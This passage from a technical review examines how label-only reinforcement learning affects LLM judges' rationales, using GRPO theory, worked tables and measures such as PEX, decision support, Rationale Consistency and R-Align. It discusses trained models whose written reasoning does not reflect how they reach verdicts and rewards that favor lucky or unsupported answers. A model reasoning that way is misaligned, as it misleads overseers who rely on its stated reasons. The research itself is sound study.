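To fix this, they sample several answers per thought, give the thought the answers' average reward, and score each answer separately. Four thoughts with four answers each did as well as or slightly better than sixteen thoughts with one answer each, and used much less compute. They tested this on math, code, vision and robotic manipulation, but not on judges.

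For a judge, the fix should take little compute, since the verdict is only about a token long and a developer can often read its probability directly from the model. It would reduce the noise in how training treats rationales, but it would not remove the incentive to override a bad rationale, because a verdict that contradicts one would still earn its own full reward.

### Lucky verdicts

Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that label-only rewards are much less suitable for judges than for math, because a judge has only two options and can often guess the right label without a sound critique. A math problem with a free-form answer has many possible wrong answers, so faulty reasoning rarely produces the right answer. Multiple-choice math questions are easier to guess, so developers often remove them from training or rewrite them so that the model has to fill in the answer. A comparison of two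 answers can't be rewritten that way.

To measure the difference, they tested several models on MATH-500, a set of math problems, and on the validation set of HelpSteer3, whose human critiques serve as a reference. Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model on MATH-500, but right verdicts with flawed critiques were common on HelpSteer3. The table adds each model's verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 from another part of the paper. The last column, calculated for comparison, assumes that a judge either knows the better answer or guesses at random.

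| Model | Verdict accuracy | Right verdicts with a flawed critique | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 65.0% | 44.24% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 22% |

The passage that reports the middle column does not define the rate. It could be the share of right verdicts that come with a flawed critique, or the share of all judgments that have both a right verdict and a flawed critique. The first is more likely, since the introduction describes flawed critiques as a share of "correct preference predictions" and a later section writes the quantity as $P(\text{process}=0 \mid \text{outcome}=1)$. If so, right verdicts with flawed critiques make up about 29%, 27% and 21% of all judgments, in the order of the table.

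The coin-flip figures assume that every wrong verdict is a guess. Guesses between two answers are right as often as they are wrong, so a judge with accuracy $q$ has one lucky right verdict for each wrong one, and the lucky share of its right verdicts is $(1-q)/q$. The measured rates of flawed critiques are in the same range, which gives some support to the guessing explanation, but they do not match its predictions closely. The two stronger models have more flawed critiques than pure guessing implies, while the weakest judge has fewer, perhaps because some of its wrong verdicts are consistent mistakes and not guesses.

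Part of that excess may come from the way it was measured. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a correct one and assessed whether the reasoning was valid. On HelpSteer3, it measured how similar the judge's critique was to the human one, so a judge that found a different valid reason could count as flawed. The contrast between math and judging therefore reflects different tests as well as different numbers of possible answers. The researchers checked several versions of the similarity measure against their own labels on 49 critiques. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the versions matched 39 to 46 of the labels, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

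These rates measure poor reference match and are weak evidence about agreement, because a judge that guesses can still write a rationale to suit its guess. The small number of possible answers affects agreement indirectly, through $\beta$. A judge that doubts a rationale for B can switch to the only other answer, which the prompt gives, whereas a solver that doubts its reasoning in free-form math still has to find the right answer. Because the judge can override its rationale so easily, the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ narrows, and the pressure for better rationales depends on that gap.

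Work on models that answer questions about images suggests that the problem is not limited to Con-J. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that GRPO can make a model's reasoning inconsistent with its final answer on multiple-choice questions. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), training on the answer alone raised accuracy from 51% to 54%, but a measure that also accounts for how reliable the reasoning is peaked at about 51.2% early in training and then fell to 47.4%. Neither paper involved training a judge, but the second result closely resembles the Con-J finding.

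### Reasons written to order

Ye and colleagues' hint-driven sampling may have added a separate problem. The hinted pair made up at least a fifth of each item's training pairs, and it was the only pair when all eight sampled verdicts were the same.

A rationale written this way doesn't have to work out which answer is better, because the prompt already identifies it. The rationale could simply say "Answer 2 is clearer and more complete". Since the training prompt omitted this hint, Con-J may have learned to justify verdicts it had already reached by other means.

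This is an inference, and no published experiment isolates it. Hints may not even lower agreement between rationale and verdict. A model told which answer to defend will usually defend it, so most hinted rationales should agree with their verdicts, and training a judge to copy them should raise agreement. Hints are more likely to weaken the verdict's causal dependence on the rationale. If rationales carry little information, the judge has to base its verdict on the answers, and nothing then keeps the rationale and verdict consistent on hard items.

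A direct test would be to grade the rationales of the Con-J version trained without hints. Judges trained with GRPO are another check, because they normally write their rationales without hints about the label. If agreement between rationale and verdict falls in those judges too, hints can't be the whole explanation.

### Contradictions and poor reasons

An example from Wang, Wang and colleagues shows how a rationale can be poor without contradicting the verdict. A judge model compared two answers to a question about the main causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and chose A for its structure and its broader list of causes. The human critic also preferred A, but because B contained historical inaccuracies, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge's verdict was right and its rationale supported that verdict, but the rationale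 missed the main reason to prefer A.

Sun and colleagues scored a similar case, the two rationales about how long light takes to travel a given distance. Both scored 1.000 for how well their stated comparisons support the verdict, so a measure of agreement would not distinguish them. For soundness, the rationale that identified the conversion error scored 0.944, and the one that accepted the wrong figure scored 0.232.

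The mechanisms divide along the same line:

| Mechanism | Effect on agreement | Effect on the quality of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends only on the verdict | None by itself | None by itself |
| Verdicts improve faster than rationales | Falls if it starts near its limit | Can still improve |
| The judge overrides bad rationales | Falls | Less pressure to improve |
| One reward covers every token | Sometimes reinforces contradictions | Slower, noisier learning |
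| Lucky verdicts | None by itself | Rewards poor reasons |
| Hinted training pairs | Unclear | May teach justification after the fact |

Only the second and third rows give a clear reason to expect what Ye and colleagues found. The fifth has the most data, but it fits just as well with a judge whose rationales always agree with its verdicts. Such a judge could learn to call whichever answer it is about to pick "clear" and "comprehensive". Label-only training would then have made its rationales more consistent but less informative.

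The mechanisms that lower agreement should also affect how often the verdict is right when it conflicts with the rationale. If verdicts are right more often than rationales overall, the verdict must be right in more than half of these conflicts. In the example of the judge that overrides half of its bad rationales, the verdict is right in every conflict. Among Con-J's judgments with low agreement scores, the verdict was right only 59.9% of the time. This comparison is rough because many of those rationales took no side, but it suggests that most of Con-J's low scores did not come from the judge correctly overriding a wrong rationale.

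## The view that rewarding the right label also improves the reasoning

Some researchers expect training a judge on the label alone to improve its reasoning as well. The reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct, but a sound rationale may lead to the right verdict more often than a faulty one, and so earn more reward on average.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* makes this case most fully. Xumeng Wen, Zihan Liu and colleagues study models that write out their reasoning, a "chain of thought", before answering math problems. They argue that a model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics can already write some sound chains, which tend to end in correct answers. Unsound chains can also end in correct answers, but less often. Rewarding correct answers should therefore favor sound chains on average, even though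 nobody checks the chains.

### The theorem

For a given question, let $p$ be the share of correct chains, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after a correct chain, and $\beta$ the chance of a right answer after an incorrect one. In the previous section, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depended on which answer a rationale favored. Here they depend on whether the reasoning is accurate and includes the steps needed to reach the answer. The theorem has three assumptions:

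- $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, which the paper calls the "Logic Prior".
- The sampled group contains both right and wrong answers, so its standard deviation $\sigma$ is above zero.
- The group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values.

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

A correct chain earns $\alpha$ on average. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the chain an expected advantage of

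$$\frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\alpha - p\alpha - (1-p)\beta}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

The same steps give $-p(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$ for an incorrect chain. If $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, correct chains have a positive expected advantage and incorrect chains a negative one, so GRPO should make correct chains more common. With a 1-or-0 reward, the paper's formula for $\sigma$ reduces to $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$.

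The proof uses a simplified version of GRPO, without the terms that keep each step small and the model near its starting point. It also applies only to the training questions. Wen and colleagues observe improvement on new questions, but say the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Two worked cases

The size of the advantage depends heavily on $\beta$. The inputs below are illustrative, and both cases assume that half of the chains are correct. The first case resembles open-ended mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number. The second might hold for a judge that chooses between two verdicts.

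| | Open-ended math | Two-way verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer after correct reasoning ($\alpha$) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Right answer after incorrect reasoning ($\beta$) | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Average reward ($\mu$) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation ($\sigma$) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Expected advantage of correct reasoning | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Right answers that come from incorrect reasoning | 5% | 43% |

The theorem holds in both cases, but the push toward correct reasoning is only about a quarter as strong in the second. If $\beta$ rose to 0.80, the advantage would shrink to about 0.07. The 43% in the last row is plausible, given how often Wang, Wang and colleagues found correct verdicts accompanied by flawed critiques.

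The second case also has a lower $\alpha$, because people disagree about which answer is better, so a judge can reason well and still miss the label. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) objects to using GRPO on preference data for a different reason, arguing that the method does not account for how different chains contribute to the probability of preferring an answer.

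### The experiments

Wen and colleagues wrote partly in response to evidence that this kind of training adds nothing new. Given enough attempts at each question, an untrained model often finds as many right answers as a trained one. *CRoS* (2026) reports that with 64 attempts, the untrained model reached 86.9% and the model trained on answers alone reached 85.4%.

Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's successes are guesses. Answers in AIME, an American math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. They therefore count a question as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and correct reasoning. They used a DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters to check each chain of reasoning three times.

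One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on about 17,000 math problems. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on two easier math benchmarks, and the two models did not differ on a benchmark with many physics problems. In a separate comparison, the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and further training brought no clear gain in math when both models had many attempts.

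The team also repeated the training, which took more than two weeks on 32 GPUs. Their model reached about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, below the 50% that the recipe's developers had reported. Its reasoning on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 training steps. In another test, the team fine-tuned the untrained model on chains from different stages of training. Later chains worked better as training data, even when the checker had found errors in them, and the final ones made the untrained model nearly as accurate as the trained one.

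This is good evidence that answer-only training can improve reasoning in mathematics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that such training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This finding is compatible with the theorem, which only concerns how often the model writes correct reasoning chains.

However, the reasoning improved more slowly than the answers. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly nearly every time, but on those questions the median share of right answers with correct reasoning was only about 0.7. Training could do little to correct the remaining flawed reasoning, because when every answer in a group is right, every chain gets an advantage of zero.

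### Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer more often

Wen and colleagues expect $\alpha$ to rise and $\beta$ to fall during training, which would widen the gap between them and speed up the improvement. The theorem does not show this, since it takes both values as given. The reward favors a higher $\beta$, because a right answer gets the full reward even after a bad chain of reasoning.

Their own results show the problem. If a model answers a question correctly nearly every time and about 30% of its chains are faulty, then even the faulty chains nearly always lead to the right answer, so $\beta$ is close to 1 on that question.

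A logic experiment is closer to a judge's task, because every answer is either true or false. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding only the answer and the format. On hard problems, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 91.3%. The share of all responses with both a right answer and valid reasoning, as graded by another language model, rose from 9.0% to 22.0%.

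Valid reasoning therefore became more than twice as common, as the theorem predicts. But only 24% of right answers came with valid reasoning after training, compared with 20% before. Assuming that valid reasoning always led to the right answer, $\beta$ rose from about 41% to 89%. Some of that increase may be trivial, since the untrained model did worse than a coin toss and may have given some unusable answers. Still, guessing can't explain 89%, so the trained model had evidently learned to find the right answer in some way that its written reasoning did not show.

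A milder version of this occurs in mathematics. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked a math model during training and found that about 30% of its right answers had flawed reasoning, even as accuracy rose. At that rate, if accuracy doubled from 40% to 80%, responses with a right answer and correct reasoning would double from 28% to 56% of all responses, which supports the theorem. But responses with a right answer and flawed reasoning would also double, from 12% to 24%, even though there would be fewer flawed responses overall. Ding and colleagues consider right answers with flawed reasoning useful early in training, when the model can't yet produce many fully correct responses, and harmful later.

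### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

If the model reaches its answer independently of the reasoning it writes, the answer is no more likely to be right when that reasoning is correct than when it is incorrect. Then $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the expected advantage is zero, and the theorem does not apply.

This can be hard to spot in averages over many questions. For example, a judge whose verdicts never depend on its rationales might give correct rationales on 90% of easy items and right verdicts on 95%. On hard items, the figures might be 30% and 60%. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, the verdict is right after 86% of correct rationales and 64% of incorrect ones. This resembles the two-way case in the table, but the gap exists only because easy items have more correct rationales and more right verdicts. GRPO compares responses to the same question, where this judge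 has no gap.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found signs of such independence on real tasks. They trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and cut its reasoning short at various points to see whether the answer changed. On 18 of the 40, the trained model's answer hardly depended on the reasoning. Where a second model also could not work out the answer from the reasoning alone, training the first model to answer without reasoning gave similar accuracy.

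Having only two possible answers does not always cause this problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle that lists the links of two separate chains in any order and gives a starting point. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains that point. Under standard assumptions from complexity theory, a model of fixed depth can't reliably do this in one step. The paper proves that a very simple model, rewarded only for the final answer, learns to follow the links one by one if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. Without those examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer.

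In that puzzle the model has no shortcut, so it can't raise $\beta$ much above one half. Even at that value, with $\alpha$ at 1 and $p$ at one half, correct reasoning would have an expected advantage of about 0.58. Judging seems to allow more shortcuts, since Con-J was about as accurate without writing a rationale.

The starting model matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites Wen and colleagues for the view that answer-only training works once a model has the right priors, and shows that a model without them can improve much less. It reports training a Llama model, and a Qwen model with extra math pretraining, on eight math problems. Llama came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 percentage points on a standard math test. Qwen took 302 steps to get that close to its own highest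 reward, and had gained 29.7 points by then. Llama's reasoning also supported its right answers much less often than Qwen's did, which suggests that Llama had memorized many of them.

Fine-tuning Llama on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning made its reasoning support its answers more often and helped it learn. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone mostly did not help. Training on eight problems is an extreme case. Con-J had far more data, so memorization on this scale is unlikely there. But the result supports the theorem's main condition, that answer-only training needs a model whose reasoning already helps it reach the answer.

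### How Con-J's rationales could improve while agreement fell

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J with DPO, which the theorem does not cover, but the same gap has a similar effect. In the two-way case above, the reasoning is correct in 57% of judgments with the right verdict, compared with 30% of those with the wrong verdict. Training favored judgments with the right verdict, so it should also favor correct reasoning on average, which is consistent with the rise in Con-J's correctness scores.

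The theorem divides rationales into correct and incorrect, but does not cover whether the verdict follows from them. During answer-only training in the image-question experiment in *Prioritizing the Best*, the share of responses whose reasoning did not match the answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

The invented figures below show how both trends can occur in a judge with roughly Con-J's accuracy in mathematics, assuming that correct rationales favor the right answer and incorrect ones favor the wrong answer.

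| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rationales ($p$) | 63% | 82% |
| Right verdict after a correct rationale ($\alpha$) | 97% | 98% |
| Right verdict after an incorrect rationale ($\beta$) | 5% | 25% |
| Verdict accuracy | 63% | 85% |
| Agreement | 96% | 94% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from better rationales, as Wen and colleagues would predict. The rest comes mainly from correct verdicts that contradict bad rationales, which lowers agreement. The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stays large throughout, so label-only training would keep favoring correct rationales even as agreement fell.

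The example probably exaggerates the role of overriding, because many of Con-J's low-scoring rationales favored neither answer. A rationale that makes a few true remarks about each answer can score reasonably well for correctness without supporting either verdict, so agreement could also have fallen while correctness rose because the rationales became vaguer.

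## How agreement between rationale and verdict is measured

Con-J's rationales may have begun to contradict its verdicts, or they may only have become vaguer. An average on the study's 1-to-3 consistency scale cannot distinguish these cases, because two middling rationales have the same average as one perfect rationale and one contradiction. Later papers define more exact measures. Two compare a rationale with the model's own verdict, while others compare it with someone else's reasons. The latter measure reference match, even where the papers call it consistency.

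### Weight of evidence

Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, studied models that classify hotel and product reviews as truthful or deceptive and then explain the classification. In their opening example, GPT-4 cites a review's positive language both as evidence that the review is genuine and as evidence that it is fake, so the explanation fits both predictions equally well and doesn't support either one.

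Their measure, PEX (for "Prediction-EXplanation"), builds on an older statistical idea called weight of evidence. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the model's prediction, $\neg a$ the opposite prediction and $e$ the explanation. The basic score compares how likely model $M$ is to write $e$ after each prediction:

$$C(e) = \log \frac{M(e \mid q, a)}{M(e \mid q, \neg a)}$$

The probability of a long text is hard to estimate reliably and depends on its length, so Zhao and Daumé use Bayes' rule to turn the comparison around:

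$$C'(e) = \log \frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log \frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)}$$

The model now reads the question and the explanation, but not the prediction, and gives a probability for each answer. The second term subtracts the estimate it gave before reading the explanation. If reading $e$ raises its probability for "truthful" from 70% to 95%, the score is about 2.1. Following earlier work on weight of evidence, Zhao and Daumé treat scores above 2 as consistent and scores below 0 as inconsistent.

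By this standard, 61.7% of explanations from the model Yi-1.5 were inconsistent, as were 75.4% from Llama-2 and 85.6% from Mistral. These figures do not show that most explanations argued for the other side. The researchers had already fine-tuned the models to classify reviews with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 93% to 94%, so the models probably assigned very high probabilities to most of their answers even without an explanation. If an explanation lowers the probability of a prediction from 98% to 90%, the score is −1.7, although the model still clearly favors that prediction.

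The researchers sampled 80 explanations for each review in their training data, and for Mistral on hotel reviews, even the highest score for each review averaged −2.1. It seems more plausible that almost any added text made Mistral less sure than that none of the 80 explanations was supportive. This is further reason to doubt zero as a dividing line, though differences in score between explanations may still be informative.

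The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. Zhao and Daumé scored the same explanations with three prompts and call the results relatively robust. Kendall's rank correlation between two prompts' scores ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.55, depending on the model and the pair. At 0.3, two prompts put about 65% of pairs of explanations in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

PEX could be applied to a preference judge by taking $a$ as the verdict and $\neg a$ as the other answer. A separate model should read the rationale, because with the judge as reader, PEX would mix agreement between rationale and verdict with the rationale's causal effect on the verdict. If a judge always picks A on some item, for example, the rationale doesn't change its probabilities, so its score is zero even when the rationale strongly supports A.

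### Support in the worst case

Sun and colleagues designed a measure specifically for judges, called decision support. The judge must follow a fixed format in which it writes observations about each answer under named criteria, declares a winner or a tie for each criterion, and then gives its verdict. Another language model checks the observations, and only conclusions that pass this check count.

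For each criterion $k$, let $d_k$ be 1 if A is better, −1 if B is better and 0 for a tie. The verified conclusions narrow $d_k$ to an interval $[L_k, U_k]$. If the rationale establishes nothing about a criterion, the interval stays at its full width, from −1 to 1. Each criterion has a fixed weight $\omega_k$, and the weights add up to 1. The least support that a verdict can have comes from taking, for every criterion, the end of the interval that is worst for it. Call this $W_A$ for a verdict of A and $W_B$ for a verdict of B:

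$$W_A = \sum_k \omega_k L_k, \qquad W_B = -\sum_k \omega_k U_k$$

Every unresolved point therefore counts against the verdict. If the result is above zero, the verdict holds however those points are resolved. The decision-support score rescales this result to between 0 and 1 by adding 1 and halving the sum.

For code and science questions, Sun and colleagues give correctness a weight of 0.40, instruction following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. The formula then gives these scores:

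| What the rationale establishes | Score if the verdict is A | Score if the verdict is B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better on all four criteria | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A is better on correctness, with explicit ties on the rest | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A is better on correctness and instructions, nothing on the rest | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| A is better on correctness, nothing on the rest | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The last row shows that the score does not measure agreement alone. On a math question, "B contains a calculation error" may be the only reason that matters, yet a judge that gives this reason and picks A scores 0.40. False claims also lower the score because checking removes them, so a judge that wrongly praises A and then picks A may score low even though its rationale agrees with its verdict.

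Sun and colleagues tested whether the measure detects contradictions, which most papers don't do. They edited 2,000 judgments and counted an edit as detected if a score fell by more than 0.05. They compared decision support with soundness, which measures whether the rationale's claims and inferences are valid, and coverage, which measures whether it addresses the important issues.

| Edit | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support |
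|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the verdict, keep the rationale | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Replace real observations with invented ones | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% |
| Remove points that support the verdict | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% |

A general score for rationale quality could miss nearly all contradictions, as soundness does in the first row. The decision support score catches nearly all of them, but it also falls in about half of the cases where only supporting points are missing. The test was fairly easy in one respect, since each edited judgment could be compared with its original, which an evaluator of a real judgment wouldn't have.

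The measure also requires rationales in a fixed format. Con-J's free-form rationales don't list a winner for each criterion, so someone would have to rewrite them or extract the winners before applying the formula, and a vague rationale may not contain any.

### Matching a list of human reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues, a team led from Alibaba's Qwen group, measure reference match with a procedure called MetaJudge, which uses the written reviews in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 splits each set of reviews into separate, specific points and drops vague remarks such as "Response 1 is better". The team kept comparisons with three to seven points, which left 1,000 comparisons averaging 4.37 points each. They checked 93 of the lists of points by hand.

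The judge then lists its own reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. In evaluations it can give only a fixed number of reasons, such as five, because a longer list would have more chances to match the human reasons. A grader model scores how fully each of the judge's reasons captures a human one, from 0 for a missing, contradictory or vague reason to 1 for a full match.

Each reason can count only once. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for human reason $i$ and judge's reason $j$, the total is the best that any one-to-one matching $m$ can achieve:

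$$S_{\text{total}} = \max_m \sum_{(i,j) \in m} s_{ij}$$

Suppose humans complain that an answer is too long and that it omits a name. The judge's first reason, "it ignores the length and naming instructions", scores 0.75 against each complaint. Its second, "it runs on", scores 0.5 against the complaint about length and 0 against the complaint about the name. The best matching pairs the first reason with the name complaint and the second with the length complaint, for a total of 1.25. Without the one-to-one rule, the first reason could be matched to both complaints, for a total of 1.5.

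Rationale Consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers over $N$ comparisons, where $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{S_{\text{total}}^{(n)}}{|R_h^{(n)}|}$$

The verdict does not appear anywhere in this formula. A judge could recover every human reason, pick the wrong answer and still score 1.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also have a grader tag seven kinds of flaw in individual reasons. They define "contradiction" as conflict with other statements in the same rationale, not with the verdict. "Non sequitur", a conclusion that does not follow from its premises, is closer to disagreement with the verdict, though it also covers small steps within one reason.

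### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* replaces the list with a yes-or-no check. A grader reads a reference rationale, picks out the decisive factors, and marks whether the judge's rationale identifies them. If $v_i$ is the judge's verdict on comparison $i$, $v_i^*$ the label and $m_i$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the paper's two main scores are

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i = v_i^*,\, m_i = 0]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i = v_i^*]}, \qquad \text{F-Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i = v_i^*,\, m_i = 1]$$

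S-Corr, the spurious correctness rate, is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive factors. F-Score, the fidelity score, is the share of all comparisons on which both the verdict and the rationale are correct. It equals verdict accuracy multiplied by $1 - \text{S-Corr}$.

Judges with similar accuracy can differ widely on these scores. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5 in its thinking mode had an accuracy of 76.0%, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B had 76.5%. But GPT-5's spurious correctness rate was 11.7% and GPT-OSS-120B's was 37.9%, so their fidelity scores were 67.1% and 47.4%.

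The fidelity score also seems to predict how useful a judge is for training other models. The *R-Align* team used several judges to train models, and the models' average performance after training correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the judge's fidelity score, depending on the dataset, but only at 0.22 to 0.38 with its accuracy. The comparison covers only a handful of judges, some of which the team had trained with the same kind of check, so the exact correlations deserve little weight.

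Spurious correctness does not measure agreement between rationale and verdict. A judge that argues for the wrong answer and then picks the right one will usually count as spuriously correct, but so will a judge that supports its right verdict with remarks about formatting. The rate also leaves out wrong verdicts, so a judge that identifies the decisive error and then names the wrong letter affects it only by reducing the number of right verdicts.

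### One comparison under every measure

These measures differ widely on the Tips advertisements from Wang, Liu and colleagues' study, on which o3 and o3-mini gave the same verdict for different reasons. The human reviewers preferred Response B. They listed three complaints about Response A (it omits the name Tips, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters) and one about Response B (it leaves out the idea of playing in advance, which the user had asked for).

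Both models chose B, but o3 scores 0.75 for recovering the length, the missing name and B's own omission, while o3-mini scores 0. B's omission counts against the answer o3 chose, which again shows that recovering human reasons is different from supporting a verdict.

The table adds a made-up third judgment, with o3's reasons but a verdict of A. The scores in the last two rows are also illustrative. For decision support, we use Sun and colleagues' weights for general questions (0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity). We assume o3's reasons show that B is better on instructions and completeness, and o3-mini's show that B is better on instructions and clarity. For PEX, we assume a separate reader that is 50% sure of B at first and 95% sure after reading either rationale.

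| Measure | o3-mini, picks B | o3, picks B | o3's reasons, picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict matches the label | yes | yes | no |
| Rationale Consistency | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| *R-Align* check | spuriously correct | right, with matching reasons | excluded from S-Corr |
| Decision support | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| PEX with a separate reader | +2.9 | +2.9 | −2.9 |

The first two judgments score very differently on the reference measures but almost the same on the agreement measures. The third judgment has the same Rationale Consistency as the real o3 judgment, 0.75, but scores far lower on both agreement measures. A fall in Rationale Consistency during training would therefore neither confirm nor contradict the result Ye and colleagues reported for Con-J.

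### How reliable are the graders?

All of these measures use language models at some point, and the models' reliability varies with the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues used their 49 labelled critiques to compare several graders. The table shows how often each grader matched the labels, first when it assessed the critique directly and then when it compared the critique with a human one. The ranges cover six ways of scoring how similar the two critiques are.

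| Grader | Direct assessment | Comparison with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 80–94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 73–86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73–78% |

A coin toss would match about half of the labels, so GPT-4o mini's 27% suggests a systematic bias and not only a lack of skill. It may have approved nearly every critique when most were bad. If 36 of the 49 critiques were bad, a grader that approved them all would score 27%, and one that rejected them all would score 73%, the same as Gemini. This is speculation, but it shows why a small test like this needs to report how many critiques were good and how many were bad, alongside the accuracy.

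Comparing critiques with human ones clearly helped all three graders, because checking whether two texts make the same points is easier than judging whether a critique is right. Checking whether a rationale agrees with its verdict is also fairly easy, since a grader can often tell which answer the rationale favors without knowing which answer is better. The graders' poor scores when judging critiques directly therefore cast more doubt on GPT-4o's correctness scores for Con-J than on its consistency scores.

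Wang, Liu and colleagues checked their measure by replacing the grader. Scores from Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1 were almost identical across judge models, with an $R^2$ of 0.983, so the choice between these two graders hardly matters. This agreement doesn't show that either grader matches reasons as a person would, because both used the same human lists and could make the same mistakes. In a second check, the ranking of judges stayed similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different human annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

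*R-Align* does compare its grader, Gemini 3 Pro, with people. Annotators took 53 correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 and marked whether each rationale was consistent with the reference. Gemini had an F1 score of 0.90 against their labels. This is encouraging but a little less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that approved every rationale would have an F1 of 0.75 if the annotators found 60% of them consistent. Gemini found about that share among Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3.

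Sun and colleagues avoid references, but their coverage score needs a model to list the issues that matter in each comparison. On 500 comparisons with human annotations, the model they chose, GPT-4o mini, found 29% of the issues that people had listed, and 32% of the issues it listed matched theirs. GPT-4o found 30% of the issues that people had listed, and 42% of its own matched. Decision support has the advantage of not using this list.

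A separate test indicates roughly how often graders raise false alarms. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 math solutions in which people had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. When asked about that step, three models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini) caught 83% to 95% of the replacements, but also rejected 10% to 30% of the original steps. When the models read whole solutions, they reported errors in 40% to 55% of the flawless ones. Newer models may do better.

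False alarms matter a lot when real contradictions are rare. Suppose 5% of a judge's rationales contradict its verdicts, and a grader performs like the best model on the single-step test, catching 92% of contradictions and wrongly flagging 10.4% of the other rationales. The measured rate would be 14.5%, and about two-thirds of the flags would be false. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the measured rate would rise only to 18.6%.

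The measured change in agreement would still have the right direction if the grader's error rates stayed constant. But training also changes how a judge writes. If later rationales are shorter or use more stock phrases, the grader may misread them more or less often, and agreement could seem to change when it had not. The grader's average accuracy across checkpoints can't rule this out, so researchers need to compare its readings with people's at both the start and end of training.

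### Good reasons that the reference lacks

Sun and colleagues object that with reference-based measures, even a perfect grader could mark a sound rationale as a failure if the reference gives a different reason. They add that a rationale can resemble the reference while relying on unsupported claims.

In the Tips ads example, the human list includes exceeding 100 characters as a fault of Response A. Three of its four ads do exceed 100 characters if hashtags count, but without hashtags the longest has 95. The user also never specified characters and could have meant words. A judge that read the limit differently and rejected A for omitting the product's name would have a good reason, but would lose credit for not mentioning length.

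*R-Align* acknowledges that several lines of reasoning can be valid, but considers this more of a theoretical problem than a practical one. It argues that strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have very low rates of spurious correctness, and that models from different companies would not keep arriving at the same reasons if the references were arbitrary.

This reply is partly fair, but the references weaken it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all of them and also graded the results. For HelpSteer3, it combined several people's reviews. The other two datasets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, had no human explanations, so the researchers told it which answer had won and had it explain why. If it found no important difference, it was to justify the label by minor factors such as tone or formatting. The references for these two datasets were therefore written to support a given verdict, much like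 the hinted rationales in Con-J's training data.

Strong models match these invented reasons better than the ones based on human reviews:

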